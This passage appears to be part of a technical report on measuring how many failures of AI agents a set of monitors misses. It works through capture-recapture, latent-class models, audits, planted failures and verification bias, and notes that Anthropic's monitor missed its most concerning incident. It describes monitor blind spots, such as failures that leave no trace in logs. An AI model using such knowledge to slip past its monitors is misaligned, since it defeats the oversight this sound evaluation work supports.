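The product of the recalls is 30% for both pairs. With a covariance of −10 points, the estimate is 30/20, or 1.5 times the true number. With a covariance of +20 points, it is 30/50, or 0.6 times the true number. A shared blind spot makes the covariance more positive, which lowers the estimate.

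The shortfall can be large even when every failure has some chance of being caught. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard failures, two separately built detectors catch 50 each on average, and 41 of these are the same failures. The formula gives an estimated total of 61 failures. Together the detectors have caught 59, so an evaluator would conclude that only two remain, when the true number is 41.

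The usual margins of error cover only random variation, so they can exclude the true number of failures. For A and B, the 95% interval is roughly 110 to 185 failures, but the true number is 100. For A and C, the interval has zero width because C caught nothing that A missed.

The evaluator also has to confirm which flags are real failures before using the formula. Most flags are false alarms, so including them all would give an estimate of 53,000 failures from A and B and about 1,170 from A and C.

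Estimating how many failures every detector missed requires at least two detectors. If A is the only detector and catches 60 failures, the total would be 60 if its recall is 100%, but 600 if its recall is 10%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that two inspectors can be enough even if nobody can match up the individual defects they found. The method relies on how closely the inspectors' counts rise and fall together from one item to the next. But it assumes that defects occur independently, at the same average rate in every item. If a few AI agents caused most of the failures, the counts would also rise and fall together for that reason, and the method would underestimate the total.

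### Trials on documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had separately read requirements documents. The experimenters had put 15 to 29 defects from each document's development back into it. Six to eight people read each document, and Briand and colleagues calculated estimates for every possible team of two to six readers.

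The estimates were generally too low, even though the readers had neither worked together nor specialised in certain kinds of defect. This was probably because some defects were harder to find than others. With four or more readers, the estimators that allowed for differences in difficulty were the most accurate on average.

No estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four readers. Briand and colleagues wanted a typical error within 20% and no wildly wrong estimates. With three readers, the jackknife estimator was typically 27% too low, and another estimator once gave 15 times the true number of defects. With two readers, the standard method that allows for differences in readers' skill gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs, presumably because those readers had found no defects in common. Extreme estimates were less common for documents with more defects, but the typical error changed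 little once there were more than 12 defects.

Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife. For two detectors, its simplest form takes the number of failures caught so far and adds half the number that only one detector caught. This gives estimates of 125 failures for A and B and 65 for A and C. Both are closer to the truth than the basic formula's estimates, but still wrong in the same directions.

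Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations made the same recommendation, but that there was little experience from real use. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that researchers should test the models on natural defects before developers rely on them. A developer with two or three monitors is in the range where the estimates were least reliable, even on short documents in which people found many of the defects.

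### Grouping failures and adding detectors

One remedy for unequal difficulty is to apply the formula separately to groups of similar failures. In the easy-and-hard example, each detector catches 45 easy failures on average, and both catch 40.5 of the same ones, so the formula gives the correct total of 50. Each catches 5 hard failures on average, and both catch 0.5 of the same ones, which also gives 50. The two estimates add up to 100, compared with 61 from the combined data.

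But an average of 0.5 shared catches means that the detectors will often share none of the hard failures, and the formula will then divide by zero. Smaller groups make this worse. According to Kurtz (2013), in *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture*, evaluators of the 2000 US census could use more than 400 groups, but they had a whole country's population to divide. The method also requires the members of each group to be equally easy to catch. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, grouped defects by how many inspectors had found them. According to Briand and colleagues, one version of this still gave estimates that were too low, and another gave ones that were too high.

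With three detectors, an evaluator can use a log-linear model to allow for dependence between any two of them. The caught failures fall into seven groups, according to which detectors caught them, and the full model has seven unknowns: one for the overall level, one for each detector and one for each pair. This leaves no data to estimate a dependence that involves all three detectors at once, so the model assumes there is none.

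That assumption can fail badly. In one of the earlier three-detector examples, every pair of detectors was independent, but 25% of failures were missed by all three. Exactly two detectors caught each of the other 75%. A log-linear model with all the pairwise terms would estimate that no failures were missed by all three.

### Anthropic's repeated search

By August 2026, Anthropic knew of four cyber incidents, and its later, much larger search found the same four. Capture-recapture therefore gives an estimate of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 incidents in total, which would leave none undetected. The first search alone found three, and comparing it with the later search gives the same estimate.

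If the searches had been independent and every incident equally easy to find, this would be fairly good evidence despite the small numbers. If there were seven incidents and each search found four, both searches would find the same four only one time in 35.

But both searches concentrated on transcripts with internet access or signs of it. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it ran the larger search, which may have made them easier to find again. If another 20 incidents had left no sign of internet access, both searches could have missed them all, and the formula would still have given four.

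### Latent-class models

Capture-recapture needs confirmed catches, whereas latent-class models try to estimate prevalence and error rates from the detectors' verdicts alone. This approach dates back at least to Dawid and Skene's work in 1979.

The simplest version assumes that every record belongs to one of two hidden classes, failures or harmless records, and that the detectors err independently within each class. The share of records that A and C flag and B passes is then:

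prevalence × A's recall × B's miss rate × C's recall
+ (1 − prevalence) × A's false-alarm rate × (1 − B's false-alarm rate) × C's false-alarm rate

Three detectors can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of records with each pattern add up to 100%, so seven shares determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three recalls and three false-alarm rates. A computer can therefore search for the values that best reproduce the observed shares. Swapping the two classes would fit equally well, so the evaluator has to assume that detectors flag failures more often than harmless records.

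Two detectors provide only three independent shares, which isn't enough to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that testing both detectors on two populations with different prevalences can provide enough. The second population adds three shares and only one unknown, its prevalence, provided that each detector's error rates are the same in both populations. That assumption would be doubtful for two AI products whose users ask for different things.

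The method works because, if errors are independent, detectors can agree more than chance predicts only by responding to the hidden class, so detectors that agree strongly must be accurate. This inference fails when errors are correlated, because detectors can then also agree by making the same mistakes. A and C share 950 flags, where chance would produce about one. A latent-class model applied to A, B and C would probably estimate that there are about 1,170 failures, of which A and C each catch about 90% and B, the best partner for A, catches about 2%. The hidden class would consist mostly of harmless records that A and C both mistake for failures.

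In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) show the effect of correlated errors when the detectors are repeated answers from one language model. They asked seven open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, and human labels served as the ground truth.

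On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula for effective votes, ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent-class model that assumed independence for each combination of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers excluded the true value in all 42 cases, and it underestimated the total error rate every time.

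A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers would accept the same wrong answer ten times in a row about once in 10 million attempts if its judgments were independent. So the model classifies an answer as right after ten acceptances, but the judge may be making the same mistake each time.

To allow for this, Zhang and Martinez give each answer its own probability of acceptance and add one unknown for how strongly repeated judgments are correlated. On the balanced set, their model's 95% intervals for prevalence and for the rate of accepting wrong answers contained the true values 90% of the time. The method generally needs at least five judgments per item, and it fails if the judge always repeats itself. It also treats the judgments as interchangeable, so it doesn't handle a set of different detectors in which only A and C share false alarms.

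### Bounds without independence

Another approach is to drop the independence assumption and accept a range instead of a single estimate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without other assumptions, prevalence could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

If each pattern of verdicts is as common among failures as among harmless records, any prevalence fits the observed patterns perfectly. Assuming that failures get at least as many flags as harmless records doesn't rule out this case, because the numbers could still be equal.

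The range narrows if the evaluator has outside evidence about error rates. Suppose tests have established that A and B together catch at least half of all failures and wrongly flag at most 0.2% of harmless records. They flag 2,089 of the million records, so there can be at most 2,089 / 0.5, or 4,178, failures. Harmless records can account for at most 2,000 of the flags, so there must be at least 89 failures.

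Reviewing the flags narrows the range much further. With 90 confirmed failures and a combined coverage of at least 50%, the total number of failures must be between 90 and 180. These limits hold no matter how the detectors' errors are correlated. But the 50% figure has to come from evidence other than the flags, and it must apply to the failures that occur in real use.

It also helps to record which detector flagged each item. Chen and colleagues estimated the prevalence of toxic text from the verdicts of three language models. Their estimated range was about half as wide when they used each model's own error rates as when they used only the number of votes.

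### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known exactly, one detector is enough to estimate prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Rewritten for detectors, it is:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

A flags 0.106% of records, has a false-alarm rate of 0.100% and a recall of 60%. The correction gives a prevalence of 0.01%, or 100 failures, which is right. But the result depends on the small difference between 0.106% and 0.100%:

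| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 267 |
| 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.11% | Less than zero |

An evaluator would need to test A on about 384,000 harmless records to estimate its false-alarm rate to within a tenth of its value. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy with an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but an interval that wide would be useless for a prevalence of 0.01%.

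Reviewing A's flags removes this difficulty. The evaluator can divide the 60 confirmed failures by A's recall of 60% to estimate a total of 100. The main risk is then an inaccurate recall figure, since a recall of 80% measured on an easier test would give an estimate of only 75.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need separate error rates. The evaluator labels a random sample of records, calculates how far the share flagged in the sample exceeds the share that are failures, and subtracts that difference from the share flagged overall. They prove that this method gives more precise estimates than the correction in large samples. But at a prevalence of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 records would contain one failure on average, so even this method would provide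 little information about how many failures the detectors missed.

### Auditing unflagged records

An evaluator can look for joint misses directly by reading a random sample of the records that no detector flagged. This requires no assumption about how the detectors' errors are related, but it takes a lot of reading.

Suppose an evaluator audits 10,000 of the 997,911 records that A and B both passed, and finds no failures. If a share r of these records were failures, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r) to the power of 10,000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.03%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that there are no more than about 299 joint misses. With 90 confirmed failures and up to 299 missed ones, combined coverage could be as low as 23%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

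| Records audited, with no failures found | Upper limit on joint misses | Lower limit on combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,985 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 75% |
| 299,000 | 10 | 90% |

The last figure is slightly pessimistic, because an audit that large covers a good part of the unflagged records. But it assumes that the audit finds no failures. The example has 10 joint misses, so an audit of 299,000 records would find about three, and the upper limit would then be about 26. Even the audit of 10,000 records would take almost four years at Anthropic's reported pace of 50 a week.

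The auditors must also recognise the failures in the sample. If they recognise only half, finding none in 10,000 records would be consistent with as many as about 600 joint misses. The evaluator can check how many they recognise by slipping known failures into the sample. Using a language model as the auditor makes a large sample practical, but the model may miss the same failures as the detectors.

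Targeted sampling can find more failures for the same effort. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged records involve deleting files and contain eight of the 10 joint misses. A random audit of 10,000 records would find an average of 0.1 failures, while auditing 10,000 of the deletion records would find an average of four. Since the evaluator read half of the deletion records, each failure found there counts as two, which gives the correct estimate of eight.

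That audit provides no information about the other 977,911 records. If the evaluator divided the effort equally and found no failures in a sample of 5,000 of these records, the 977,911 could still contain up to 586 failures. A single failure in that sample would count as 196 in the estimate. So targeting is a good way to find missed failures where people already suspect them, but it can't replace random sampling for setting an upper limit on their number. Auditing the records that scored just below a detector's threshold has the same limitation, because a failure in a blind spot may have a very low score.

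### Planted failures as a yardstick

Mills proposed in 1972 that developers could estimate the number of bugs in a program by adding some bugs of their own. If testers find 80% of the planted bugs, they have presumably found about 80% of the natural ones too. For detectors, this gives:

estimated failures = natural failures caught / share of planted failures caught

If A and B together catch 90 of 100 planted failures, their catch rate is 90%, so the 90 natural failures they caught imply a total of 100 natural failures. The earlier 95% interval for this catch rate, 82% to 95%, gives a total between 95 and 110. The audit of 10,000 records gave a much wider range, from 90 to 389. Unlike capture-recapture, planting doesn't assume that the detectors miss failures independently.

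The method assumes that planted failures are as easy to catch as natural ones. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others objected in 1984 that planted bugs are much easier to find. If the planted failures were easier to catch, and A and B caught 98 of the 100, the estimate would be 92 natural failures, with two missed instead of 10.

Capture-recapture avoids planting failures by testing B on the failures that A caught. These failures are natural, but they are only the ones that were easy enough for A to catch. The NASA experiments compromised by putting back real defects that people had found later. A developer could do the same with past AI failures, including those discovered through an outside complaint or by accident, but the test would still contain only failures that somebody had eventually found.

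An audit can reveal when an estimate based on planted failures is badly wrong. If the estimate is that 10 natural failures were missed but the true number is 500, a random audit of 10,000 unflagged records would find about five, with a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the true number were 50, the audit would probably find none.

### Failures that leave no trace

More data cannot always solve these problems. In *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, Huggins (2001) concluded that when some members of a population are easier to catch than others, its size can't be determined without further assumptions. In *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, Link (2003) showed that populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same catches, even in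 very large samples.

In this example, three detectors are equally good and err independently on each failure, but some failures are harder to catch than others. In one population, each detector has a 30% chance of catching each of 1,750 failures and a 70% chance of catching each of another 250. In the other population, the chance is 10% for each of 1,750 failures and 50% for each of another 1,050.

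| Average number of failures | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by all three detectors | 133 | 133 |
| Caught by exactly two | 441 | 441 |
| Caught by exactly one | 819 | 819 |
| Missed by all three | 607 | 1,407 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,800 |

An evaluator sees only the first three rows, which are the same for both populations, so combined coverage could be 70% or 50%. Collecting ten times as many records would multiply every number by about ten but would not show which population is real.

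Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. In *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) responded to Link with a general criterion for when a family of models determines the population size. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models*, accepts that the size may be identifiable within one family, but argues that one can't tell from the data which family is right. An evaluator who assumes a particular pattern of difficulty will get a definite estimate, but a colleague who assumes a different pattern may get a very different estimate from the same flags.

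The detected failures can still provide a lower limit on the share that was missed. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one way of estimating this share converges on the highest lower limit that the data can support. The data cannot provide an upper limit, because some failures may have no chance of being detected. For example, detectors that rely on an AI system's log would raise the same flags if there were 10 or 10,000 more failures consisting only of actions missing from that log.

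## How unknown blind spots distort the scores

Estimating how many failures all the detectors missed requires planted failures or a large audit. Many evaluators skip this step and score their detectors against the failures they already know about. If those same detectors found most of the known failures, the reference labels will leave out failures in the detectors' shared blind spot.

### Counting only the known failures

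Suppose an evaluator runs detectors A and B together, reviews every flag and confirms 90 failures. If the evaluator assumes there are no others, the pair has caught 90 out of 90. If the evaluator runs A with C instead and confirms 60 failures, the same assumption means that pair has caught 60 out of 60.

| | A with B, measured | A with B, true | A with C, measured | A with C, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
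| Combined coverage | 100% | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| A's recall | 67% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Partner's recall | 56% | 50% | 83% | 50% |

Any set of detectors would score 100% by this method, so the measured coverage is uninformative. The individual recalls are misleading too. A raises the same flags in both tests, but its measured recall is 67% when paired with B and 100% when paired with C, because B finds failures that A missed and C doesn't.

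The evaluator can fix the ranking by scoring both pairs against one list of everything that A, B and C caught. That list has 90 failures, so A with B scores 100% and A with C scores 67%. In general:

measured coverage = true coverage / share of all failures on the list

Both scores are still too high, but by the same factor, so the evaluator would correctly conclude that A with B catches 1.5 times as many failures as A with C.

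### Using one detector's catches as the reference

A developer who already runs A may use A's past catches as a test set. B catches 20 of those 60 failures and C catches 50, so B's recall appears to be 33% and C's 83%, though both are really 50%. If the evaluator treats every other record as harmless, B's 30 unique catches also count as false alarms. A alone has 100% coverage by this standard, so B would seem to add 1,029 false alarms and no catches. C would seem to add only 100 false alarms, so it would look like the better partner.

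A redundant detector does well in such a test because it misses the same failures that are missing from the reference. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates this with a constructed example in which a fifth of patients have the disease and the reference test finds only half of them. The reference test never gives a false positive. The new test has a true recall of 80% and a true false-alarm rate of 10%:

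| How the new test's misses relate to the reference test's | Measured recall | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 17.8% |
| Correlated (0.4) | 96% | 16.0% |

The correlated test looks better on both measures, although its true error rates are the same.

Some comparisons against an imperfect reference are still useful. In a simulation, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors, but not the other's, were strongly correlated with the reference's. But a developer looking for a partner for A may well have to choose between a detector that resembles A and one that doesn't.

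### Reviewing only flagged records

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis with an invasive procedure only when a screening test is positive, so they rarely discover the cases that the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 people who have a scan:

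| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so each case found among them represents ten. Scaling up both groups to include people who had no biopsy gives 67 cases caught out of 117, a recall of 57%. This correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were just as likely to have the disease as those who didn't.

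The corrected recall also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, it would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test, where one missed case would have lowered the corrected recall from 100% to 70%.

The correction would be even less useful for detector A, whose true recall is 60%. Suppose reviewers read all of A's flags and a random 10,000 of the 998,940 records it passed. About two-thirds of the time, they would find no failures in the sample and estimate A's recall at 100%. If they found one, it would represent about 100 missed failures, and the corrected recall would be 38%. Finding more would lower the estimate further, so no possible result would be close to 60%.

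Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

Some evaluators use a cheaper method to check passed records than flagged ones. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better at identifying both sick and healthy people. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to have people read the flagged records while a language model, which may share the detectors' blind spots, skims the rest.

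Limited checking can even reverse a ranking. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* (Glueck, Lamb and colleagues, 2009) examines a trial design in which everyone takes two screening tests. Anyone with a suspicious result on either test then has an invasive examination, while researchers watch everyone else for symptoms. The worse test can look better under this design when researchers compare the tests across all possible thresholds. At thresholds looser than the one used in the trial, a test gets credit for an extra case only if the other test or later symptoms revealed it.

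An evaluator can make the same mistake when comparing the addition of B with a looser threshold for A. Suppose the loosened A flags 2,089 records, as many as A and B flagged together. On the list of 90 known failures, it can gain at most the 30 that only B had caught. Any of the 10 joint misses it caught would count as false alarms, so it couldn't score higher than A and B together even if it caught all 100 failures. A fair comparison requires the evaluator to review the loosened A's extra flags too.

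### The penalty on a new detector

Suppose the developer keeps the 90 failures that A and B found as a permanent test set and later tries a new detector, D. D catches 40 failures: 22 that A caught, 10 that only B caught, and 8 of the 10 that both missed. It also raises 1,000 false alarms on records that neither A nor B flagged.

| | With the old labels | After reviewing D's new flags | True |
|---|---|---|---|
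| D's recall | 36% | 41% | 40% |
| D's false alarms | 1,008 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures D adds to A and B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Coverage of A and B | 100% | 92% | 90% |

The old labels count D's eight most valuable catches as false alarms, so D appears to add only false alarms to A and B. Reviewing D's 1,008 new flags corrects this and lowers the measured coverage of A and B from 100% to 92%, so the developer should recalculate older scores before comparing them with new ones.

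### Pooled judgments in search-engine evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with this problem for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to a query, but nobody can read a whole collection. Random sampling doesn't help much. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) notes that relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would probably contain none.

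The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluation workshops, uses pooling. Several search systems each supply their highest-ranked documents for a query, and people judge every document in the combined pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. This is very similar to reviewing every record that any detector flagged and treating the others as harmless.

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that the relative scores of TREC systems seemed reliable but that their recall was overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably not been found. His method can also check for a penalty on new systems. The researcher removes the relevant documents that only one participant contributed, then rescores that participant as if it had arrived after the judging. A developer could do this with detectors by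 deleting B's unique catches from the list and recalculating its recall, which would fall from 56% to 33%.

This check can reveal a blind spot only if at least one participant lacks it. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, ran a stronger test on a collection from 1999. They had people judge the documents retrieved by modern neural search systems, which didn't exist when TREC built the collection. They also had people judge documents from two newer keyword-based systems and from 52 of the original entries that had not contributed to the first pool.

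People judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 relevant ones, compared with 4,728 already known. Adding them hardly changed the ranking of 134 search runs. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was above 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

The old collection held up so well partly because people had helped to build it. Some of the original entries involved manual work, such as rewording queries and judging results, and 1,131 of the relevant documents came only from these entries. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and added the results of modern systems to the pool instead, they recovered fewer than 100 of them. Without the manual searches, the list would have lacked about a fifth of the known relevant documents, but the ranking would still have had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original.

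So a stable ranking is poor evidence that the reference labels are complete. The result is also less reassuring for detectors than for search engines. Voorhees and colleagues explain that a new search system would be ranked unfairly only if it found many unknown relevant documents and placed them above most of the known ones. But a detector may be worth adding for a handful of failures that nothing else catches.

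A larger news collection from 2005 did have a serious gap. Most of the systems in its pool favoured documents containing words from the topic's title. One system instead built its queries from documents already judged relevant in an older collection, and found about 405 relevant documents that no other system did. If it had been submitted after the judging, its score would have been almost a quarter lower.

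The obvious remedy is to judge a new system's unjudged results. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested this on four datasets by hiding the relevant documents that only one family of search models had found. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and judging the hidden documents corrected all 19. That correction was almost certain, because the missing judgments had caused the errors. The result is mainly useful for showing how much the effect of missing judgments varies, from 10 wrongly ordered pairs on one dataset to none on another where the families retrieved more of the same documents.

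### Error rates from another AI system

Error rates measured on one AI system may not hold for another, even if the reference labels were excellent, so reusing them can distort the scores. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites, without rerunning it, an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of successful runs when the runs were short, but only 18% to 48% when they were long. An agent that tends to produce long runs would therefore look worse than it is, even if the judge doesn't know which agent it is judging.

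The usual correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula described earlier, with one pair of error rates for every agent. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains in an agent's corrected success rate. In terms of how often the judge accepts each kind of run, it is:

error = (success rate × change in acceptance of successes + failure rate × change in acceptance of failures) / (original acceptance of successes − original acceptance of failures)

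Suppose the judge originally accepted 80% of successes and 10% of failures. A new agent succeeds half the time, but the judge accepts only 60% of its successes and still 10% of its failures. The error is 0.5 × (−0.2) / 0.7, or about −14 percentage points, so the correction gives a success rate of 36% instead of 50%. The correction ranks a worse agent above a better one when the errors favour the worse agent by more than the true difference between their success rates.

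Detectors have the same problem. Suppose half of the 100 failures in the running example occur in short runs and half in long ones. A catches 40 of the short-run failures and 20 of the long-run ones, while B catches 15 and 35. They share 10 catches in each group. If another AI system has nine-tenths of its failures in long runs, the detectors' recalls change even though the detectors do not:

| Failures | A | B | A or B | A or C |
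|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in long runs | 60% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Nine-tenths in long runs | 44% | 66% | 90% | 44% |

If the second system has 100 failures, A catches 44 of them. Dividing 44 by A's old recall of 60% gives an estimate of about 73. A system with 80 failures and the original mix would get a correct estimate of 80, so the system with more failures would look safer.

The combined coverage of A and B stays at 90% for any mix of these two groups because each detector is strong where the other is weak. But a new AI system may also fail in ways that neither detector catches.

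Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on four partly simulated agents. Reusing one pair of error rates never gave the right ranking in 250 trials, and the estimate of one agent's success rate was off by about 25 percentage points on average. Having people label a random sample of each agent's own runs reduced the largest average error to less than 0.3 points. This method works well for success rates, but it takes a lot of labelling when failures are rare. In another of their simulations, people labelled 12% of the runs. Labelling the same share here would mean reading 120,000 records to find about 12 failures.

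Measuring error rates separately for each kind of run also takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided the runs into 48 kinds, 600 labels gave adequate data for kinds that made up only 21% of the target runs, and 4,800 labels raised that share to only 80%. Because failures are rare, a developer can plant them in the new system's own records, but the planted failures should cover the kinds of run that this system produces most often.

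### Weighting failures by severity

Even a complete list of failures can give a misleading score if some failures matter much more than others. Suppose the 10 failures that A and B both miss are severe, and the developer counts each one as equal to 10 ordinary failures. Replacing B with D would then be an improvement:

| | Failures caught | Coverage by count | Coverage by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
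| A with B | 90 | 90% | 47% |
| A with D | 78 | 78% | 79% |

D catches eight severe failures, which puts it ahead at any weight above 2.5. No weights could put A with C ahead of A with B, because A with B catches everything A with C does.

An evaluator who knew only about the 90 failures would know of no severe ones, so weighting the failures by severity would change nothing. Counts can also mislead in practice. Anthropic's offline monitor caught two of the three incidents but missed the most concerning one.

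Severity weights also depend partly on judgement, and a few severe failures can dominate the total. In this example, catching one more severe failure would raise weighted coverage by about five percentage points. It's better to publish the number of failures caught at each severity level, so readers can apply their own weights.

### Reporting the results for a set

A single coverage figure can't show where the reference labels came from or which failures they may leave out. A more useful report would separate the evidence about known failures from the estimate of unknown ones. For A with B, it might look like this:

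| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Known failures in short runs | A caught 40 of 45; B caught 15 of 45 |
| Known failures in long runs | A caught 20 of 45; B caught 35 of 45 |
| Confirmed unique catches | 40 by A; 30 by B |
| Joint misses on planted failures | 10 of 100 |
| False alarms with an alarm budget of 2,089 records | 1,999 |
| Coverage estimated from planted failures | 82% to 95% |
| Coverage estimated from an audit of 10,000 unflagged records | 23% to 100% |

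The pair caught all 45 known failures in each group, but only because the list of known failures came from A and B. The evaluator should add failures found in other ways, such as through a user's complaint, because only those can reveal what both detectors missed.

The evaluator should also break down the planted failures by kind. If both detectors miss the same ten failures, an even spread across several kinds would suggest that the pair is imperfect everywhere, while ten of the same kind would suggest a shared blind spot.

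The alarm budget belongs in the report because reviewers who can't read every flag will confirm fewer failures.

The report should give both coverage ranges, because only the wide one, from the audit in the previous section, allows for the possibility that natural failures are much harder to catch than planted ones. Neither range accounts for failures that left no trace in the records, so the report should also list any activity the detectors could not observe.

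### When the range is too wide to guide a choice

A developer could reasonably object that a range of 23% to 100% doesn't help them choose a detector, since the same audit for A with C would give almost the same range, 17% to 100%. Planted failures would separate the pairs clearly, giving 82% to 95% for A with B and about 50% to 70% for A with C, but the developer would have to trust that planted failures resemble natural ones.

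More sophisticated statistics can't remove this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues prove that any method that computes a valid 95% interval for prevalence from detectors' verdicts alone must return an interval of 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

The developer doesn't need to know the total number of failures to choose between B and C. If the total is T, coverage is 90/T for A with B and 60/T for A with C. T cancels in their ratio, so A with B catches 1.5 times as many failures as A with C.

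Medical researchers use the same reasoning. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that a trial that checks only people with positive results can't measure either test's recall, but can measure the ratio between the two recalls. If the tests are given to separate groups, this ratio is valid only if the disease is equally common in both. In a cervical screening trial they discuss, more women dropped out when a health worker was to collect the first sample than when they could collect it themselves. If the women who dropped out were at higher risk, a simple comparison would be unfair. Running both pairs of detectors on the same records avoids this problem, which could arise if they ran on different products.

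The ratio also doesn't require the detectors to be independent. By contrast, *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports absolute recalls as well as ratios, assuming that almost no women who tested negative on all three tests would have the disease. A developer can't assume the same about AI failures if the detectors may share a blind spot.

The evidence for preferring B to C is very strong here. A with B catches 30 failures that A with C misses, and A with C catches none that A with B misses. If the two pairs were equally good and the failures were independent, the chance that all 30 would be caught only by A with B would be about one in a billion. The same method can compare B with D. When added to A, B catches 30 more failures for 1,029 extra reviews, while D catches 18 more for 1,018, but eight of D's are severe. The developer can decide which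 is more valuable without knowing how many failures remain undetected.

The comparison depends on reviewers checking all the relevant flags and recognising the failures among them. It also doesn't show whether the better pair is good enough. If there are 1,000 failures instead of 100, A with B still catches 1.5 times as many as A with C, but its coverage is 9% instead of 90%. A developer deciding whether to let an AI agent delete files without supervision would need to know which total is closer to the truth.
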